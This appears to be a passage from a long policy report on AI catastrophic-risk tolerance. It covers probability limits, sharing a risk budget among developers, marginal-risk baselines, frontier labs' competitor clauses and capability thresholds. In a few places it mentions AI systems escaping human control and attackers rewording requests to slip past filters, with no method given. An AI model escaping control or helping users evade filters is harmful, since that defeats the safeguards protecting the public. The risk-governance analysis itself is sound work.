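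Laws and standards tend not to specify an acceptable probability of harm. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That definition sets a severity but not a maximum probability. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lets each organisation base its limits on quantitative metrics, qualitative characteristics or both.

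Companies have done little better. Campos and colleagues found no developer that explicitly defined its risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI's framework zero on this point. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that are too vague to enforce consistently.

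Company leaders and researchers have been more willing to estimate the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Some circulating figures are unreliable. Whitworth attributes an estimate of 10% to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that figure came from the podcaster Lex Fridman, and Pichai only called the underlying risk "pretty high".

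Russell's limit applies to each year, but most of these estimates have no stated period. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) separates yearly risks, such as an asteroid strike, from the risk of a one-time event, such as the creation of a particular technology. The table converts the estimates to yearly risks by assuming that the danger is spread evenly over a decade or a century.

| Estimate | As published | Yearly risk if spread over a decade | Yearly risk if spread over a century |
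|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% within a decade | Above 1 in 95 | Does not apply |
| Hinton | 10–20% | 1 in 95 to 1 in 45 | 1 in 950 to 1 in 450 |
| Musk | Up to 20% | Up to 1 in 45 | Up to 1 in 450 |
| Amodei | 25% | 1 in 35 | 1 in 350 |

These estimates are personal judgements from people who chose to publish a figure, and they don't all measure the same thing. Whitworth says Amodei was asked about "catastrophic harm to humanity", which could include disasters that most people survive. But even an estimate of 1 in 950 would have to be about 100,000 times too high for the risk to meet Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million.

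A developer could reply that the estimates cover the whole future of AI, including systems not yet built, while a release decision concerns one model. It could believe without contradiction that AI carries a 10% risk and that its next model adds almost nothing to that risk. This reply is reasonable for a single release but much less convincing for a company that uses each model to help build the next.

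### Dividing the limit among developers

Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. A company can't use that total until someone has divided it. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI-caused event that kills 1,000 or more people. This is a generous allowance, since the British limits for transporting dangerous substances would class that risk as unacceptable. If five developers share it equally, each is allowed a yearly risk of 2 in 100,000. If each developer then divides its share equally among four routes to such an event (a biological attack, a chemical attack, a cyberattack on infrastructure, and a system that escapes human control), each route is allowed 5 in a million.

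Adding the 20 shares gives back the original 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. The sum is conservative because the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. If all 20 were independent, the combined chance would be 99.995 in a million, almost the same as the sum. The difference is larger if developers count some of the same events. For example, if a single plot with a 1 in a million chance of success would use all five developers' models, and each developer includes it in its own estimate, the sum counts the plot five times and the true total is at most 96 in a million.

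The sum is conservative only if the developers have counted everything. A fifth route that nobody thought of would add to the total without counting against any developer's share. The causation test can leave another gap. If the plotters could have carried out the attack with any one of the five models, each developer can truthfully say that it would have happened without its own model, and all five could leave it out of their estimates. To close this gap, the rules would have to make each developer count such an attack in full.

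When a sixth developer arrives, either the total rises or everyone's share falls.

| Yearly chance, in a million | Five developers | Six developers, same shares | Six developers, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each route | 5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Each developer | 20 | 20 | 16.7 |
| All developers | 100 | 120 | 100 |

To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, each of the original five has to give up a sixth of its allowance. A company already at its limit would need to strengthen its safeguards or withdraw a model because a new competitor had entered. A regulator could avoid this by holding back part of the allowance for newcomers, but limits would then be stricter from the start. The regulator would also need a rule for mergers and splits, since equal shares would let a company double its allowance by splitting in two.

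If society's limit of 1 in 10,000 is not divided among the five companies, each might treat it as its own, and the total risk could reach 5 in 10,000 even if they all comply. A company that sets its own limit should therefore state what share of society's total it is claiming and how many other developers it assumes there are.

### Whether benefits justify a higher limit

AI could bring very large benefits, and a limit on risk that ignored them would be too strict. Koessler and colleagues think that whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits, and that greater benefits can justify a higher limit. It is harder to say whether benefits can justify any level of risk, however high.

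Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives a year. Delaying its release by three months for more safety work would mean 2,500 fewer lives saved. If the work lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, it would prevent nine expected deaths. If only lives count, the company should release the model now. But if the work lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would prevent about 8,000 expected deaths, and the company should wait.

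Large benefits can therefore justify more risk of a limited disaster, but they do much less to justify a risk of extinction. The example also compares releasing now with releasing later, which is usually the choice a company faces. A company that instead compares releasing its model with never releasing it will overstate the benefits lost by waiting.

Counting lives also leaves out who benefits and who dies. The victims of an attack may never have used the product, so they need a limit on their risk that applies regardless of the benefits, just as a factory's neighbours do.

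Koessler and colleagues distinguish between setting a risk limit, when benefits should count, and applying it, when regulators often say that benefits should no longer excuse an unacceptable risk. Some AI companies still count benefits at the second stage. Ziosi and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that Meta assesses benefits alongside risks, and that Anthropic's 2025 policy weighs the two when defining its deployment standards. They consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. One alternative they mention is robust decision making, a method from climate planning that tests each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success. It can identify a choice that avoids disaster in most of those futures without requiring a single best estimate, but the company would still have to decide how many bad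 futures it is willing to accept.

It is safer to count benefits only once, when setting the limit. Otherwise, each new model will seem valuable enough to deserve an exception, especially to the company about to sell it.

### Irreversible harm and future people

After a reactor accident or a plane crash, investigators can find the cause and regulators can tighten the rules, but extinction would leave nobody to do either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts two other outcomes in the same category: the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. In both, people would survive but could no longer correct the mistake.

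Repeated exposure to a risk matters more when a single failure would be irreversible. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds up to a 63% chance over a century, while Russell's 1 in 100 million adds up to 1 in a million. A limit for irreversible harm should therefore cover the whole period of exposure as well as each year.

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. If the future would otherwise contain 100 times as many people and their lives counted equally, the figure would be more than 800 million.

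Philosophers disagree about whether to count future generations when setting an acceptable level of risk. Some hold that a life that never begins is a loss like any other, which makes extinction so bad that almost any reduction in its probability outweighs every other goal. Others hold that people who never exist can't suffer a loss, so only the deaths of living people count. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the judgements that make it hard to agree on limits.

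A company can often act without settling this dispute. At £2 million per life, one of the values regulators might use, the eight million lives expected to be saved by a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk are worth £16 trillion. That would justify enormous spending even if future people counted for nothing. A risk that exceeds a limit set to protect living people would also exceed any stricter limit that included future generations. The dispute affects the decision only when the estimated risk meets the first limit but not the second.

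### Harms that resist numbers

Some harms are hard to measure in deaths or dollars. A government that used AI to monitor every citizen might kill nobody and cause no measurable economic damage. Ziosi and colleagues note that tests of what a model can do are poorly suited to revealing risks to fundamental rights. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for harms such as deception and discrimination, while others see serious conceptual problems in translating such harms into the terms of risk management.

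Part of the difficulty is measurement. The approach of Campos and colleagues helps because it requires a number only for the probability. A limit could combine a written description of a scenario, such as a government using the company's model to identify and arrest peaceful protesters, with a maximum probability for that scenario. People can agree that this would be a grave harm without agreeing on how many deaths it equals.

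But some people would object to any such probability because they believe a right is a claim that others may not trade away. In their view, cheaper software can't justify a 1% chance of violating a right. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds draw mostly on the ethical principle of utility, which concerns overall welfare, and that other principles may call for other criteria, such as the consent of the people affected. Limits can also be designed to take fairness into account. For instance, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits where the risk falls on schools, hospitals and prisons.

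For things a company does deliberately, an outright rule is better than a limit on the probability of harm. A company can refuse to sell a system for mass surveillance without estimating any risk. But a rule can't eliminate the chance that a customer breaks the terms of use or that someone steals the model, so the company still has to decide how much of that risk to accept, even if the harm is a violation of rights.

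### One unacceptable risk in an otherwise acceptable model

A developer in the allocation example has a total allowance of 20 in a million. Suppose its model carries a risk of 14 in a million from biological attacks and 2 in a million from each of the other three routes. The total is exactly 20, but the biological risk is almost three times its share of 5.

If all four routes lead to the same kind of harm, there is a good argument for letting the model pass. Each death counts equally whatever causes it, and the developer may be able to reduce cyber risk far more cheaply than biological risk. A single limit on total risk, like the combined limit for rocket launches, lets the developer make reductions where they cost least.

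The argument is weaker if different people bear each risk, because reducing one risk doesn't compensate the people who face another. It is also weaker if the estimates differ in quality. A well-supported reduction in cyber risk shouldn't offset a biological risk that might really be 50 in a million. In these cases the separate limits should be binding.

Separate limits are not enough either, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Koessler and colleagues note that, for systems it classes as high-risk, the EU AI Act requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable. This is a sensible rule for frontier models too. If a model fails on one route, the company can try to fix it rather than abandon it. For example, it could block detailed virology questions, or answer them only for laboratories it has checked, and then estimate the risk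 again.

### The case against numerical limits

The most serious objection to all these numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate AI's risks well enough to compare them with the limits. Researchers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail, and they have few accident records to rely on instead. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about who might attack, so neither has all the relevant information.

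Anterola and colleagues show the current limits of risk estimates. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. They add up the results to get the expected harm that AI causes. They could do this for cyberattacks, although many of the inputs were their own illustrative assumptions. One starting point, the present cost of cybercrime, was about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological attacks, they judged the evidence too thin to support a numerical limit.

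The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a simple model from insurance in which harmful events arrive at random and each causes a random amount of damage. To use it for AI, an analyst would need to know how often such events happen and how much damage they tend to cause. It is difficult to foresee all the ways extreme harm could occur, let alone assign each a frequency.

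Very low limits make this problem worse. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious error and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the calculated figure. To show that a model meets Russell's limit, a company would have to be almost certain that its reasoning had no such error. At present, the limit would effectively prohibit any system that could plausibly cause extinction. Russell would probably accept this, since Koch describes Russell as wanting developers to prove safety before deployment.

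Numerical limits also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. The LessWrong post *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, which collects probability limits from many fields, warns against regulation that invites "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". Koessler and colleagues share this concern and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest giving each assessor only one step of an attack, such as acquiring or releasing a pathogen, which makes it harder for an assessor to steer the final figure towards a desired answer. The company still decides which steps to include, so this protects against biased assessors better than against a biased company.

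The main reply to these objections is that a company without a stated limit still acts on an unstated one. If its managers believe that a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and go ahead, they have accepted at least that much risk. Campos and colleagues observe that developers set their tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders can't tell what it is. Refusing to give a number leaves the decision no less uncertain and prevents other people from challenging it.

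A stated limit on risk fixes the standard before the test results come in. It also lets the company compare dangers in the same units, so that it doesn't spend heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one. Finally, it leaves the company free to find better or cheaper safeguards, which a rule prescribing particular measures might discourage.

The risk estimates are still unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use model capabilities, rather than the estimates themselves, as the main trigger for safeguards or a halt. A company would first set a risk threshold, then work out roughly which capabilities would push the risk above it. For example, it might estimate that a model that can only explain textbook virology would stay below its limit for biological attacks, while one that can guide a novice through growing a virus would exceed it. It would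 then set a capability threshold somewhere between the two and test whether its models reach it. The risk threshold justifies where the capability threshold is set, and the tests are much more reliable than a direct estimate of the probability of an attack.

Under this advice, a company may also keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given its own risk estimates, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or thinks the capability is especially beneficial. This is reasonable while the estimates are poor, but it restores some of the discretion that a limit is supposed to remove. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could at least oblige the company to run further tests or to notify its board or a regulator, which might be able to veto the release. The company would then have to justify its distrust of the estimate to someone outside the team that wants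 to release the model.

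## Measuring risk against a baseline

Part of the risk that a company wants to limit would exist without its model. People tried to build biological weapons long before there were language models, for example. Marginal risk is the part that the model adds, meaning the risk with the model minus the risk in a chosen baseline:

marginal risk = R(baseline + model) − R(baseline)

Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people is 10 in a million in the baseline and 12 in a million once the model is available. The marginal risk is the increase of 2 in a million, and the absolute risk is the total of 12 in a million.

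R can also stand for several measures at once. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the formula to an organisation that adds AI to its evaluation of contract bids, which people used to do without it. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the old process is the only standard available. R covers safety, fairness, privacy and cost, among other measures. The new process may do better on some and worse on others, so someone still has to decide whether the gains make up for the losses.

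### What the baseline contains

A company can measure its model's risk against a world without modern AI, the tools available at some earlier date, its rivals' current models, or everything on the market, including its own previous model. The choice of baseline can completely change the result. The figures below are invented and show the chances in a million of a biological attack in a given year.

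| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Risk with the model added | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| AI models available in 2023 | 12 | 31 | 19 |
| Rivals' current models | 28 | 32 | 4 |
| All current models, including the company's own | 31 | 33 | 2 |

The model is the same in every row, but it adds less risk in the lower rows because attackers there already have other models that can do much the same thing. If the company's limit were an increase of 5 in a million, it could release the model only under the last two baselines.

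Alaga and Chen (2025) call the two kinds of baseline pre-AI and post-AI in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline might include only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which one applied. Koessler and colleagues raise the possibility that a company would also count models it expects its rivals to release in its baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

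Some dangers have a pre-AI baseline of zero. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the baseline for misuse from historical records and case studies, but notes that loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline. All of the risk from loss of control is therefore marginal risk, meaning risk that AI adds.

### Why companies measure the increase

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Researchers can give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a weapons-related task. The comparison shows how much the model helps, even if nobody knows how many terrorists there are or how likely they are to try. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), consider the general approach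 sensible for this reason.

Another argument for using a baseline is that if anyone can download an equally capable model for free, a company that withholds its own deprives legitimate users of it and stops few attackers. In the last row of the table, withholding the model would lower the risk only from 33 to 31 in a million. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It treats the added risk as minimal if a model only provides what is already cheap and easy to get, and reserves the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

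According to the same framework, comparing an open model with a baseline on release day doesn't show how much harm it could do later. Users can retrain it in ways that weaken its safeguards, and if attackers can trick a model into answering, better reasoning makes it more useful to them. Most evaluations don't compare models systematically with a baseline.

Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, as under the French railway rule GAMAB, but a new metro line usually replaces an older system. A new AI model joins those already on the market, so the total risk can rise even if each model is as safe as the last. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they give is biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working on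 an already studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

### How small increases add up

Suppose each new model may add up to 10% to the risk already present, including the risk added by earlier models. After twelve releases, the risk could be 1.1^12, or about 3.1 times its original level, even though every model stayed within the limit. Six companies that each released two models a year could reach that level in one year and almost ten times the original in two.

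Risk compounds when each release is judged against a baseline that includes earlier releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily cause exponential growth in overall risk, and calls it bad policy to judge an open-weight release against the developer's previous one. Limiting the absolute increase from each release slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If the limit is 5 in a million per release, twelve releases could add 60 in a million.

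A company can also pass the test by dividing one large increase in risk into several small ones. A model that raised the risk by 30% would fail a 10% test, but three successive models that each raised it by 9.2% would pass and raise it by about the same total. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, makes this objection and suggests that if there were only one developer, it could instead face a limit on how fast it adds risk. But the post notes that with ten developers, even increases of 1% a month from each would add up to about 10% a month.

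The post also argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total, which is still far too high if the total is a serious chance of extinction. A reader replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, the first to build one determines the outcome, and each has a 10% chance of making its system safe enough. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

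The reader's arithmetic is right, and it makes marginal risk look worse as a basis for policy. Each of the three developers can truthfully claim to add 2.88 points, but these add up to less than 9 points, so no developer counts the remaining 80 or so points of the danger as its own.

One remedy is a fixed baseline. If every model had to stay within 10% of the original risk, the first release in the example would pass, but the second would fail because it would take the risk to 21% above the original. But a fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages, because testers have to estimate what today's attackers could do with the tools of 2023. A model that merely matches those already on sale would also show a large marginal risk.

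An absolute ceiling limits total risk directly. If the original risk were 10 in a million and the ceiling 20 in a million, seven releases of the permitted size could go ahead, but an eighth would bring the total to 21.4. Somebody would have to track the combined risk of all companies' models. A careful company that came late might find that others had used up the allowance, though dividing it among developers in advance would avoid that. Marginal risk would still help developers under a ceiling choose which model to release or which safeguard to adopt.

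Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. These steps are less demanding than a ceiling on risk. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort, and unless developers do so, outsiders can't interpret a claim that a model adds little risk.

### What companies allow themselves if rivals are less careful

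By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors. Williams and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Microsoft and Amazon, which mention it only briefly. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compares its models with public research and tools such as internet search.

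| Company and version | What rivals' models or conduct can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability | Confirm the rival's release, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, give public notice, stay stricter than the rival |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether it holds back a highly capable model | Explain the comparison in a risk report, with approval from the board and a separate trust if it plays a major role |
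| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | How securely it protects a model | The model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model reaches the critical threshold at all | The catastrophe could happen without this model |

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework*. The section allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a system with a dangerous capability and no comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI keeps its own "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

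Anthropic's position has changed more. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

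GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on 2 December 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

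Anthropic now uses two baselines. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons measures how much a model would help compared with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, so rivals' releases can't make the threshold harder to reach. But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, it may argue that its own risk is relatively low given the risks other developers' systems already pose.

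Google DeepMind says some of its safeguards are effective for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The company had gone further in an earlier version, saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September 2025.

Meta's approach is the most permissive in principle, because its threshold itself includes the comparison with a baseline. A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, both could fall outside that definition. A developer using it could then conclude that a safeguard was never required, whereas OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing one.

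### When a rival's model makes a safeguard pointless

To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model had crossed a threshold. It would know much less about a competitor's model. Public descriptions may exaggerate what a model can do, and developers keep some safeguards secret, so a company could overestimate a rival model's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards. Either error would make relaxing the company's own safeguards look less harmful than it is.

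The company also has to show that total risk would stay about the same. For deliberate misuse, that is true only if attackers know about the rival's unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Attackers may use the best-known model regardless of its safeguards, and they may do more damage with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

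The argument that a company can safely lower its safeguards to match a rival's mostly fails for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives fatal medical advice to one in a million of them each year, causing ten deaths. If a company with 100 million users lowered its safeguards to the same level, its chatbot would cause another 100 deaths a year. The argument is no better for loss of control. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is 1.99%, assuming they act independently, and they might also help each other.

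Relaxing safeguards therefore adds little risk only when the danger is misuse and attackers can easily find the models and substitute one for another. A clause limited to that case would be much easier to defend than one covering every danger in a framework.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that an extra safeguard would achieve little and that a pause by careful developers alone could do harm. If others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

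Stopping alone has a real downside, but the strength of the argument depends on how much a company reduces other developers' risks by staying in the race. In an invented example, if two developers' models each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 1.99%, and it falls to 1% if one developer stops. Continuing would be justified on safety grounds only if that developer's research and influence eliminated practically all of its rival's risk. If its own models carried only a 0.2% chance, it would have to reduce the rival's risk by about a fifth, to 0.8%. That is more plausible, but it is still a large effect for a company to assume it has, particularly when the assumption allows it to keep selling its product.

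These clauses protect a careful company's revenue, research and influence over regulation. But the company no longer assures outsiders that it will stop at a known point, which was their main reason to value the promise. The clauses also remove a reason for rivals to improve, because a developer has less to fear from being careless if it knows others will do the same. A single defector can then quickly lower everyone's standards.

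The company may also increase its legal exposure. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An AI company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it would also find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

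OpenAI's conditions limit some of these problems. Public notice gives governments and customers a chance to object, although other companies also learn from it that they may now do the same. The duty to remain stricter than the rival prevents a company from becoming the least strict developer, but allows it to come very close. If the rival's filter blocked 50% of dangerous requests, a company that had blocked 99% could satisfy this condition by blocking 51%. The most important of the four conditions, that overall risk not rise meaningfully, would have to prevent that. It would be far stronger if someone outside the company checked the evidence and "meaningfully" had a numerical definition.

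Anthropic relies more on internal approval and disclosure. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution to risk is small. These duties require Anthropic to explain its reasoning, but they don't set a level of absolute risk at which it must stop.

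Anthropic commits to delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, which is one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or is close to one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed to match their protection. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor has or is close to such a model and can't make the argument. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

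These conditions became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that their catastrophic risks were low. The filing does not identify the future models or give a date for them, so outsiders can't tell from it whether either commitment to delay applies.

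## Turning an acceptable risk level into limits that can be measured

A company that has accepted a yearly risk of 5 in a million can't check a model against that figure directly. Testers can measure how many virology questions the model answers correctly, or how often its filter lets a dangerous request through, but no test gives the probability of an epidemic. The company therefore needs a second set of limits that its testers can measure, and an argument that a model within those limits is also within the accepted risk.

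### From a risk tolerance to a test score

Campos and colleagues describe how a company can turn an acceptable risk level into measurable limits. The company first states its risk tolerance, then builds a risk model, which breaks a route to harm into steps (for example, finding a weakness in a firm's network, writing malware and installing it) and gives each step a probability or quantity. It uses the risk model to derive two thresholds. One is for a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable sign of how large the risk is, and the other is for a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. If an AI model reaches the KRI threshold, its safeguards must meet the KCI threshold.

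In one invented example, a company wants to keep the yearly chance of causing $500 million of economic damage below 1%. Once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the company must protect it at level 3 on a scale of security against theft. The score is the key risk indicator (KRI), and the security level is the key control indicator (KCI).

As a basis for the 60% figure, Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which tasks a model would have to manage before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then become the test. A score on this test would indicate how much a model could help criminals, which a score of 60% on most AI benchmarks doesn't, because they exist to compare models with each other. Campos and colleagues concede that present methods can't rigorously establish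 such links between test scores and risk.

Model capability is the most important KRI, but a company can also track external signs, such as growing criminal use of language models. KCIs cover three kinds of protection. Containment KCIs concern who could steal or gain access to the model, and deployment KCIs concern how easily users can get around its safeguards. The third kind is for models so capable that a company needs positive evidence that they won't cause harm by themselves. One candidate measure is the share of a model's internal components that researchers can explain accurately. When the paper appeared in early 2025, nobody had shown that a method of this kind gave strong guarantees for a large language model.

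### A worked example

In the earlier example of dividing society's limit among developers, each developer could add 5 in a million a year to the risk of a biological attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five groups a year attempt such an attack with one developer's model, and that without safeguards the model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The risk model is then a single line:

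added yearly risk = attempts per year × added chance of success per attempt × failure rate of safeguards

With no safeguards the failure rate is 1, and the added risk is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005, or 1 in 200 a year. That is a thousand times the budget, so the safeguards may fail in at most one attempt in 1,000:

maximum failure rate = 0.000005 / (5 × 0.001) = 0.001

If ten groups a year make the attempt instead of five, the safeguards can fail no more than once in 2,000 attempts. The same limit applies if there are still five groups but the model adds 2 in 1,000 to each group's chances instead of 1 in 1,000. If both inputs double, the limit is once in 4,000. If only the budget doubles, the limit relaxes to once in 500. A company could therefore need safeguards twice as good because twice as many groups were trying to misuse its model, even if the model hadn't changed.

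The same formula gives the KRI threshold. A model that adds no more than 1 in a million to each group's chance of success stays within the budget without any safeguards. Suppose experts have linked scores on a practical virology test to the help a model gives:

| Score on the virology test | Added chance of success per attempt | Safeguards may fail at most |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Up to 1 in a million | Every time (none needed) |
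| 30% to 60% | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Once in 100 attempts |
| 60% to 80% | Up to 1 in 1,000 | Once in 1,000 attempts |
| Above 80% | Up to 1 in 100 | Once in 10,000 attempts |

Once a company has fixed any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, the third follows. It can in principle choose which two, but as Campos and colleagues observe, few safeguards exist against the most serious dangers, so a developer mostly has to take its safeguards as given and limit the model's capabilities. If the best safeguards available fail once in 1,000 attempts, this company can't go ahead with a model that scores above 80%. Under Campos and colleagues' proposal, it would pause development until it has better safeguards.

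An "attempt" here means a whole plot, not a single request to a chatbot. A group might reword its request 100 times. If each wording has an independent chance of getting through, the filter can let through only about 1 in 100,000 of them to keep the failure rate per plot at 1 in 1,000. A company that measured a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per request and thought it had met its KCI would be over its limit by a factor of almost 100. Banning accounts makes the limit much easier to meet. If the group loses access after three tries and can't open another account, a failure rate of 1 in 3,000 per request is enough.

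Such a rate is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that safeguards fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 plots, testers would have to simulate about 3,000 plots without a failure, and the simulated plotters would have to be as skilled and persistent as real ones.

### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish a chain of numbers like this one. Their frameworks set capability thresholds, which describe in words what a model can do, and list the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them. The three companies also focus on different harms.

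OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately avoids a statutory definition with fixed numbers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm but gives no figure for either. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe under OpenAI's definition but might not be catastrophic under Anthropic's, and outsiders can't tell how Google would class it.

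For chemical and biological weapons, each company has two thresholds. Google DeepMind's also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company and threshold | What the model can do | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "Significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Filters on answers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for ways around the filters, security controls |
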